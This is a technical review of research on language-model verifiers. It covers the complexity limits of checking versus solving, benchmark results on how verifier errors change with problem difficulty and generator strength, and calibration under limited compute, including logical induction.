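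A single-pass verifier can be weaker than a generator that reasons at length, even if both have the same weights. Suppose a network is asked whether a path leads from S to T in a large graph, and it writes out a search and answers "yes". The same network, used as a single-pass verifier and shown only the question and the answer, would have to decide within TC⁰ whether the path exists. If TC⁰ ≠ NL, no network can do this for all graphs. A verifier with the same token budget as the generator avoids this limit because it can repeat the search.

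Written reasoning should matter less for tasks that are already in TC⁰. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports no benefit and no consistent harm from it on such tasks. This only weakly supports the theory, because the models may have done too well without written reasoning to leave room for improvement.

### Checking a transcript in parallel

A single-pass verifier can also overcome its disadvantage if it is given the generator's full working. Take a graph with the one-way links S→A, S→B, A→C, C→A, B→D, D→E and E→T. A solver has to follow links one after another to find a path from S to T, and may lose time in the loop between A and C. A verifier checking the proposed path S, B, D, E, T only has to confirm that S→B, B→D, D→E and E→T are all in the graph. The lookups don't depend on each other, so a network can do them all at once and combine the results with one AND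 gate. The network would need to do more lookups for a path with 10,000 links, but it would not need to be deeper.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, model reasoning with such graphs, where points are intermediate conclusions and links are valid inferences. They prove that checking a listed path is in TC⁰, whereas finding a path is as hard as any problem in NL. If some conclusions need several premises at once, finding a valid chain of inferences is as hard as any problem in P.

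No fixed-depth transformer can find paths in all graphs in a single run unless TC⁰ = NL. Their paper misstates this condition. It says that finding a path is beyond TC¹, the class of majority circuits with logarithmic depth, unless NL = TC¹. But complexity theorists have proved that NL lies inside TC¹, which fits Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a logarithmic number of layers is enough.

Parallel checking works for any computation that a generator writes out in full. In a complete record of a Turing machine's run, each symbol depends only on a few neighbouring symbols from the previous step, so a verifier can check every symbol at once. A single-pass verifier could therefore check the solution to any problem in P, provided that the solution comes with a full record that fits in the verifier's context window. In principle, it could also check every city on a 1,000-city route in one pass,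 instead of one token at a time.

Checking a "no" requires a different kind of transcript because, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, a path can prove that two points are connected but not that they are unconnected. A generator can instead list every point reachable from the start. In the example, A leads only to C and C leads only back to A, so the list is {A, C}. A verifier can prove that no path leads from A to T by confirming that T is not on the list and that no link leaves the list. It can check all the links at once here too.

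Most written reasoning gives some intermediate steps and skips others. Suppose the generator gives only the points S, D, T. Neither S→D nor D→T is a link, so the verifier has to find the missing points B and E itself. If the gaps have a fixed maximum length, a constant number of further stages can fill them. If they get longer as the problem grows, filling one means solving the same path-finding problem.

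| What the verifier sees | What it has to do | Can it do this in one run, for graphs of any size? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer "yes" | Decide whether a path exists | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| A path with gaps | Find every missing stretch | Yes if the gaps have a fixed maximum length; otherwise no, if TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| The full path | Look up every link | Yes |

A verifier that judges answers by their transcripts will reject some correct answers, because a transcript can contain an error even when its answer is right. For example, one false link in a proposed path does not rule out another path. The theorem also assumes that each step is easy to check. Checking one sentence of an argument in ordinary language can require a computation as hard as the original problem, or a fact that the network never learned.

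### Learning to check without learning to solve

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training finds such weights for Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips along a graph's links that visit every point exactly once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every graph that has one. Checking a proposed cycle is much easier, and a network can do it in parallel, as it can for a path.

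Each prompt in the experiment described a graph that contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The answers came in pairs of orderings of the graph's points, one that formed a cycle and one that did not. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of verifier from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to score the correct ordering higher. An explicit reward model has an added final layer that outputs a score. An implicit reward model gets its score from the language model's own probabilities:

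score = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant.

Both verifiers ranked all the training pairs correctly. Averaged over three training runs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. The implicit model can also generate answers, because it is a language model, but it did not produce a correct cycle for any graph in the training or test set.

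The model can rank cycles it never writes because the score depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, and that probability can remain tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If this probability starts at one in a trillion and δ/β is 5, the factor is about 148, so the trained model may still write a correct answer only once in almost 7 billion attempts.

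This is good evidence that learning to check does not require learning to solve. It is weaker evidence that the network could not have learned to find cycles, because it was trained only to rank answers. Ranking two answers to the same problem is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single answer, which requires a threshold that works across different graphs.

The paper's main finding is that implicit reward models rely heavily on the exact tokens in an answer. In tests on general chat data with six language models, they were usually less accurate than explicit reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. A change of wording can therefore cause errors on cases that the network has enough compute to check.

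### The cost of never accepting a wrong step

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mistakes a verifier must make while learning to check reasoning step by step. The verifier starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is always correct. It receives one transcript at a time and either accepts it or identifies the first faulty step, and an expert then reveals the correct verdict. Accepting a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. The transcripts can arrive in any order, so the results still hold if a generator adapts to the verifier's verdicts.

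If accepting a faulty step and rejecting a correct one count equally as mistakes, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a verifier that starts with 1,024 rules makes at most 10 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step has to reject any step that a remaining rule rejects, and each mistake may eliminate only one rule.

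For example, suppose each of the 1,024 rules forbids a different kind of inference and allows all the others. The strict verifier may wrongly reject 1,023 kinds, one after another, before only the correct rule is left. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every inference until it wrongly accepts the forbidden kind, and that mistake identifies the correct rule.

Other sets of rules are less favourable. For any set of 1,024 rules, the general bound in *Verify to Amplify* gives these limits:

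| Soundness mistakes allowed | Maximum number of mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Completeness mistakes, where the verifier rejects a correct step, often do less harm than accepting a faulty step, because the generator can retry a rejected step but builds on an accepted one. If each step has a 50% chance of being correct, a generator working alone completes 20 steps without an error about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier that sends back each faulty step, it needs about 40 step attempts in total.

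These bounds don't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes, but they assume that the candidate rules include a perfect one and that an expert can point to the first faulty step. If a verifier's compute budget is too small for the check, none of the rules it can carry out is perfect, so the guarantee no longer applies and the verifier may keep making mistakes however many transcripts it sees. The bounds limit only the number of mistakes. They don't show how much computation the learning takes or whether ordinary neural network training would stay within them.

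### Checks longer than those in training

A generative verifier may have to write longer checks for hard cases than any it saw in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study when a transformer can learn written reasoning that still works at greater lengths. In their idealised model of learning, training favours a simple network that reproduces every example up to length n. They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, this network can be guaranteed to continue longer examples correctly only for problems in TC⁰. With suitable weights, a transformer that writes out its reasoning can solve any problem in P, but training on shorter examples is not guaranteed to find weights that work on longer ones.

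The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value stored at a given place. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing how the model writes its reasoning. Each place gets its own signpost token, and the model records each change of value, so it can work out the current value by counting the changes. A transformer can then learn to carry out any computation at greater lengths, provided the vocabulary can grow with the problem.

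Their experiments broadly support this. Transformers trained from scratch failed on longer versions of parity, Boolean formula evaluation and permutation tracking. Signposts and records of changes improved performance. Parity is in TC⁰, so a task's membership in that class does not ensure that a network will learn to handle longer inputs.

The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but the claim that formula evaluation or tracking rearrangements lies outside TC⁰ depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The choice of learning model also matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title indicates. Even when a network eventually learns to handle longer inputs, it can be impossible to know in advance how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*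 (2026) proves that no computable formula gives a sufficient length for transformers in general, although there is an exponential bound for those with fixed precision.

A generative verifier can therefore fail on a long check well before it reaches the token cap. These errors become more common as checks get longer, but raising the cap would not correct them.

### Training one skill and testing the other

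Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to check answers, even if checking is often easier than solving. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each model for correct answers and another only for correct verdicts on its own answers, and trained each version for 1,000 steps.

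Verification was measured by having the models judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and generation by the average share of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after generation training | Correct verdicts after verification training | Problems solved after generation training | Problems solved after verification training |
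|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Generation training barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle model's worse. But it raised the largest model's accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from verification training. Three models are too few to tell whether the difference between the two kinds of training disappears as models get larger.

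Training on verification has a more consistent effect on problem solving than training on problem solving has on verification. Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer after verification training and 4,458 after generation training.

Verification improved although the networks stayed the same size, so many of the earlier wrong verdicts were avoidable at that size. This does not show that training can correct errors on hard cases, because Chen and colleagues discarded every problem for which all of a model's own answers were wrong. No model therefore practised verification on the problems hardest for it.

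## How do verifier errors change as problems get harder?

Verifiers reject more correct answers as problems get harder, at least on problems with short answers. On proofs, most verifiers err mainly by accepting faulty arguments, although some of the strongest now also reject many valid ones. The difference comes partly from how a verifier can check each kind of answer and partly from how researchers label the answers.

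### Short answers

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed results for short answers. They used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, about half of them in mathematics and the rest testing knowledge or reasoning about written passages. Their models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. They split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

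The true positive rate fell steadily from the easiest group of problems to the hardest in all three subject areas, while the true negative rate showed no clear trend. Difficulty may lower the true positive rate by more than these results show, because most correct answers to hard problems come from strong generators, and verifiers are slightly more likely to accept a correct answer from a strong generator than from a weak one.

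Case studies suggest that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. On a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, which may lead it to reject a correct one.

As a simple model of the error rates, suppose a verifier solves the problem correctly with probability s and accepts an answer only if it matches the verifier's own. Its true positive rate is then s. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes a mistake that leads to the same answer. If m is the probability that a mistake does so, the false positive rate is (1 − s)·m.

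| Invented case | s | m | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% | 10% | 90% | 99% |
| Hard problem, many different wrong answers | 20% | 10% | 20% | 92% |
| Hard problem, one popular wrong answer | 20% | 70% | 20% | 44% |

Between the first two rows, the true positive rate drops sharply while the true negative rate hardly moves, which resembles the main finding. In the last row, the verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues also found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard problems about written passages. Those questions mostly offer three or four options, so a verifier's wrong answer will often match the generator's.

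Verifiers may have been right to reject some of the answers that the study counted as correct. The study checked only the final result, but the prompt told verifiers to identify any mistakes in the response. Suppose that a question has ten options, that 20% of attempts are right, and that a model guesses at random when it does not know the answer. About 44% of the correct answers are then lucky guesses, compared with about 1% when 90% of attempts are right. A verifier that rejects a lucky guess for its bad reasoning lowers its own measured true positive rate. Lucky guesses cannot explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appeared in mathematics, where most problems have no options to guess from.

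The models in the study are now old, and most did not reason at length. Zhou and colleagues also tested two that did, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Their true positive rate again fell on harder problems, but so did their true negative rate. The finding that error detection does not change with difficulty may therefore not apply to newer verifiers.

### Errors by stronger generators

A verifier is much less likely to reject a wrong answer when it comes from a stronger generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so problem difficulty does not explain the gap.

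The written solutions probably misled Qwen2.5-72B into accepting 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. If it had accepted them because it solved the problems again, it would have had to make the same mistake as Qwen3-32B at least 83% of the time. In the case studies, strong generators carried an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the argument, while weak generators tended to contradict themselves in ways the verifier could detect.

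Filtering helps weaker generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. On the hardest and easiest problems, filtering added 10 points or less.

### More capable verifiers

Models that solve more problems are usually better verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship weakens or disappears on hard problems. On mathematics problems with a success rate between 10% and 30%, balanced accuracy rose with the verifier's own problem-solving ability only up to a point, then levelled off near 0.65. On hard knowledge questions, balanced accuracy stayed flat as problem-solving ability increased. On problems of medium difficulty, the two kept rising together, with a correlation above 0.9.

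Their data do not support the general conclusion that current verifiers are limited by how they look for errors rather than by model capacity. The study counted a problem as hard if these 15 models rarely solved it, so no verifier in the sample was likely to be good at the hard problems. A plateau across that range does not predict how well a model that can solve most of the hard problems would verify them.

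A month later, much stronger models did well on harder problems in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whole solutions to olympiad problems. The task and labels differ from the earlier study's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 0.65 is clearly not a general ceiling for verifiers on hard mathematics.

### Olympiad proofs

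Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking every step and marked 58% of them correct. They counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound.

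The researchers tested 29 verifiers. These are the results of six of them on single steps:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weakest verifiers approve almost everything, so their high true positive rates are weak evidence of skill. A program that always answered "correct" would score 100%. The labelling rule makes the right-hand column look somewhat worse than it should, because a verifier that misses one early error will usually accept the steps that depend on it. But the pattern is similar for whole solutions, where GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of flawed ones and Llama-3.3-70B only 16.5%.

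Some of these verifiers scored much higher on older benchmarks. On ProcessBench, where a verifier has to name the first incorrect step, the step verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. These scores are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so the score is low if either rate is low.

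Harder problems are only one possible cause of these drops. ProcessBench's solutions also come from weaker generators, and most of its problems require a single final answer. Generator strength clearly had an effect within Hard2Verify, where all three models that wrote solutions also acted as verifiers. They most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed errors most often in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

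Pandit and colleagues also report that verifying is still easier than solving. For each of the three models, they compared the share of its own steps that were correct with the share of those steps that it later judged accurately. The second share was higher on nearly all problems. However, a verifier that accepted every step would make the two shares equal without checking anything. The second share is higher whenever a model rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones, so this result is weak evidence that verification is easy.

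### University-level proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested 11 newer models on 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts judged each proof and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The benchmark also tests whether a verifier rejects an invalid proof for the right reason. Another language model compared each stated reason with the experts' notes, and its judgments matched those of human assessors in 96.7% of cases.

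| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5-xhigh gave a wrong or inadequate reason in about a quarter of its correct rejections. Scoring only the verdict therefore overstates how well a verifier understands a proof. When scoring also required a correct reason, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1, at 65.1.

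These rates come from a selected set of proofs. Kong and colleagues had another model judge each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. That removed the obvious cases, so the same verifiers would probably do better on an unselected set.

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly because it missed errors in the reasoning or gaps in the structure. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated customary omissions or harmless notation as real errors. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

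Kong and colleagues also report separate results for 91 proofs of doctoral-exam problems, which allows a rough comparison by difficulty. Ten of the 11 models rejected invalid proofs for the right reason more often on these than on the full benchmark. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs, compared with 78.9% on the full benchmark. For the strictest verifiers, harder proofs seem to have had the same effect as harder short-answer problems. But the sample is small, and the results for weaker models such as gpt-oss-120b hardly changed.

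On the same 91 proofs, models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Proving ability therefore had little relation to the overall verification score. Using the best problem solver as the verifier may make verification stricter without making it more accurate.

Training can correct many of these errors without making the network larger. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on expert verdicts and explanations, then tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. It rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs, up from 51.6% before training, and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones, up from 76.1%. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 80.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones. The trained model may have had an advantage, because its training data included other proofs of the benchmark's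 problems.

To compare models with human graders, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to mark them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution. With an official solution and a marking scheme, the models did better on average but stayed below 0.70, so having to solve the problem was only part of their difficulty.

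### Why the two tasks produce different errors

When a problem is too hard for a verifier to solve, the verifier can reject correct short answers and accept flawed proofs. It can check a short answer by comparing it with its own result, but if it cannot solve the problem, it will usually get a different result and reject the answer, whether or not the answer is right. A proof has no final result to compare, so the verifier has to find a flaw in the argument. If it cannot follow the argument well enough to find one, it has no specific reason to reject the proof.

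Pandit and colleagues give an example from a problem shortlisted for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. The expert marked the step as incorrect because two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step and did not mention that the proof covered only one input.

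The way studies label answers also affects which verifier errors they count. Short-answer studies label an answer correct if its final result is right, even when the reasoning is flawed, so rejecting the answer for that flaw counts as a false rejection. In proof studies, the same flaw can make the whole answer incorrect, so accepting it counts as a false acceptance.

However, the task alone does not determine whether a verifier errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. A verifier that accepts a proof only when it can confirm every step will reject valid proofs it cannot fully check, and GPT-5.5-xhigh seems to behave somewhat like this. Short answers have exceptions too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It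 also cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in the second test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to detect.

### Verifiers from the same family

When only the strongest models can attempt a problem, a developer may have such a model check its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that this helps less than using a model from another family (a series such as Llama or Qwen). The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to science questions.

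Their main measure is verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's own accuracy. If half of a generator's answers are correct and 75% of those the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 25 percentage points. This is the expected improvement in accuracy if the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family.

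Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more a generator's written solutions resembled the verifier's, the more of its wrong answers the verifier accepted. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if similar models make similar mistakes and fail to recognise them.

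Strong models may also find few errors when they verify their own work because they have already checked it while solving. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 problems and corrects 30 of them as it works. Its first check missed the other 10, so a second check of the same kind will probably miss most of them too, while a model with different weaknesses has a better chance of catching them. However, counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking, and it does not show that the checks corrected anything.

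If a verifier from another family catches a mistake with a similar amount of compute, the mistake can be caught within that budget. The study is less informative about verifiers that run out of compute, because it capped outputs at 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final verdict. Its error rates would therefore exclude cases where a verifier reached the cap before deciding.

Verification also helped more with reasoning (here Sudoku, 3-SAT and competition or school mathematics) than with questions that test knowledge, as Davis and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues put matrix multiplication among the tasks where verification helps less, arguing that there is no shortcut for checking a product, but Freivalds' test provides one, at least for large matrices.

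### An audit in research mathematics

Benchmarks use problems with known solutions. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind and several universities used an AI verifier on problems that were listed as unsolved, and then had mathematicians examine what it had passed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent includes a verifier that judges proofs written in ordinary language, and 212 answers came back as potentially correct. The mathematicians could not give a definite verdict on 12 of them. They graded the other 200 as follows:

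| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if every technically correct answer counts, and 6.5% if the answer also has to address the intended problem. Nobody graded the answers to the other 488 problems, so the audit cannot give a true positive or false positive rate. Some of the grades may also be wrong, because the first round of grading was fast and most of the graders were not experts in the relevant field.

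The verifier could have had low precision even if it was good at spotting errors, because few answers to open problems are correct to begin with. Repeated attempts lower precision further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Aletheia as an agent that generates, verifies and revises proofs. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong proofs has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of them.

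The 50 answers to unintended problems are a different kind of failure. In some cases, the published statement contained transcription errors or omissions. More often, the agent had not received the database's definitions and chose another valid meaning of a technical term. More computation would not have supplied those definitions. A formal proof checker would not have caught these cases either, because it confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written.

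Eight of the 13 remaining solutions turned out to exist already in the literature, and the team spent more time searching for such earlier solutions than on any other step. That left five problems that Aletheia had at least partly solved and that had no known earlier solution. By November the count had dropped to four, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

AI checkers can also report too many false errors when they review mostly sound work. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), such checkers have found errors in published papers that experts then confirmed, but their precision was low, so experts also had to spend time on many reported errors that were not real. The paper therefore sets a limit on false rejections and tries to catch as many real errors as possible within it.

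## Must a verifier beyond its limit be miscalibrated?

A verifier can be calibrated on problems it cannot check. Suppose 20% of the answers to a set of hard problems are correct, and the verifier has too little compute to tell which. If it scores every answer 0.20, it is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 50%, no better than chance.

The mean squared error of the scores separates these two kinds of loss. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let c(s) be the share of correct answers among those that score s. Then

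mean squared error = average of (s − c(s))² + average of c(s)·(1 − c(s))

The first term is the calibration error. The second is zero only if the verifier never gives a correct answer and a wrong answer the same score. In the example, scoring every answer 0.20 gives 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and scoring every answer 0.90 gives 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65.

Limited compute can keep the second term high but not the first, because a lookup table that replaces each score s with c(s) removes the calibration error and takes almost no computation. Building the table requires labelled answers, and 100 at a given score are enough to estimate c(s) to within about 10 percentage points. The table is reliable only for the mix of problems that the labels came from, and a verifier that is calibrated on the whole mix can still be badly calibrated on its hard problems.

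### Recognising a case that is out of reach

Suppose a verifier judges 900 easy proofs, half of them valid, and 100 hard proofs, of which 20 are valid. It finds the flaw in every invalid easy proof and scores those proofs 0, but it never finds a flaw in a hard proof. That leaves 550 proofs in which it finds no flaw.

| Verifier | Score for the 450 easy proofs (all valid) | Score for the 100 hard proofs (20 valid) |
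|---|---|---|
| Recognises which proofs are too hard | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Does not recognise them | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both versions find the same flaws, and both are calibrated over all 1,000 proofs, since 470 of the 550 (85%) are valid. But the version that cannot recognise hard proofs overstates their chance of being valid by 65 percentage points. A verifier is therefore miscalibrated on hard cases only when it cannot do the check and its score does not reflect that.

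Recognising a hard case can take much less work than solving it. A verifier may be unable to confirm that a route through 40 cities is the shortest, but it can easily count the cities. A generative verifier that reaches its token cap before giving a verdict also leaves clear evidence that the check is incomplete. But a verifier that overlooks a gap in a proof may leave no such evidence, because its written reasoning can look the same as it would for a complete proof.

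Average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs, has a formal version of this distinction. An errorless heuristic is a fast algorithm that either gives the right answer or outputs a symbol meaning "don't know". Other heuristics always answer but are wrong on a small share of inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* points out that replacing each "don't know" with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless heuristic into one of the second kind. The reverse conversion is harder because the algorithm has to identify its own wrong answers. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) notes that determining when to output "don't know" may itself be difficult. Complexity theorists define a separate class of problems for each kind of heuristic. When the algorithms may use randomness, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) calls the class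 for errorless heuristics AvgBPP and the other HeurBPP.

A heuristic that is wrong on 5% of inputs can give every answer 95% confidence and be calibrated overall. But if all its errors fall among the hardest 10% of inputs, it is right on only half of those.

### The Benford test

A verifier also needs to know what score to give a case it recognises as too hard. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for mathematical statements that a program has too little time to settle. Its test uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, which grows extremely fast. The first number is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

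Every number 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 begin with a 1, and the long-run share is provably log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, as Benford's law predicts. If nothing else about 3↑ⁿ3 helps to predict its first digit, a program without time to compute that digit should assign a probability of about 30.1% to a 1. The program passes the Benford test if its probabilities approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

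A programmer could pass this test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the paper also defines a general version. It covers every "irreducible pattern", a simple sequence of statements whose truth looks like flips of a biased coin to any program with limited time. If a selecting program k bits long picks out some of the statements, the share of true ones among its first m picks must differ from the coin's probability p by less than c·k·√(log log m)/√m, for some constant c. Real coin flips would vary by about as much. A program passes the general test if its probabilities approach p on every such pattern.

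Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes. To assign a probability P to statement number N, it considers all short programs X that select a class of statements containing N, and all short programs Y that select another such class. For each pair, it examines earlier statements that belong to both classes and that it has time to settle. If Q is the number of these statements and F is the share that are true, the algorithm chooses the P that minimises

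max over Y of min over X of max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) )

where K is the length of a program in bits. In effect, it looks for a simple class of similar statements whose known frequency still holds when other programs try to split the class into likelier and less likely parts. For a verifier, the corresponding method would be to score an answer by how often similar answers turned out to be correct.

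This shows that calibrated guessing under a time limit is possible, but the algorithm has to run more than N⁴ times as long as the programs that try to find a pattern. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so an algorithm could give absurd probabilities to the first billion statements in a sequence and still pass. Applying the general result to 3↑ⁿ3 also requires assuming, without proof, that its first digits form an irreducible pattern.

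### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives calibration and many other properties from a single condition. The paper treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover slowly settles statements, and prices can change every day. Polynomial-time programs called traders buy and sell at these prices. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

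This condition leads to calibration because traders can profit from miscalibrated prices. If statements priced at 80 cents are true only 60% of the time, a trader who keeps selling shares in them earns 20 cents per share on average, and its profits grow without limit. By the theorem, if the fraction of true statements among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. Where no trader can find a useful pattern, the price approaches the base rate. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, assuming such digits are hard to predict.

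Even the right probabilities can look badly calibrated if the share of true statements never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a group are all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of π is even. The right probability for each statement is 50%. But if the first three groups are false and the fourth is true, then 1,000 of the 1,111 statements so far are true, or 90%. If the next 10,000 are false, the share drops to 9%. Similarly, if 1,000 answers in a benchmark all depend on one unproved lemma, a verifier that gives each a reasonable score of 0.50 will look miscalibrated whether the lemma is true or false.

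A stronger theorem applies when a polynomial-time program can compute the outcome of each earlier prediction before the next one is due. In that case, the average difference between price and truth approaches zero. Verifiers for unsolved problems rarely get such prompt feedback.

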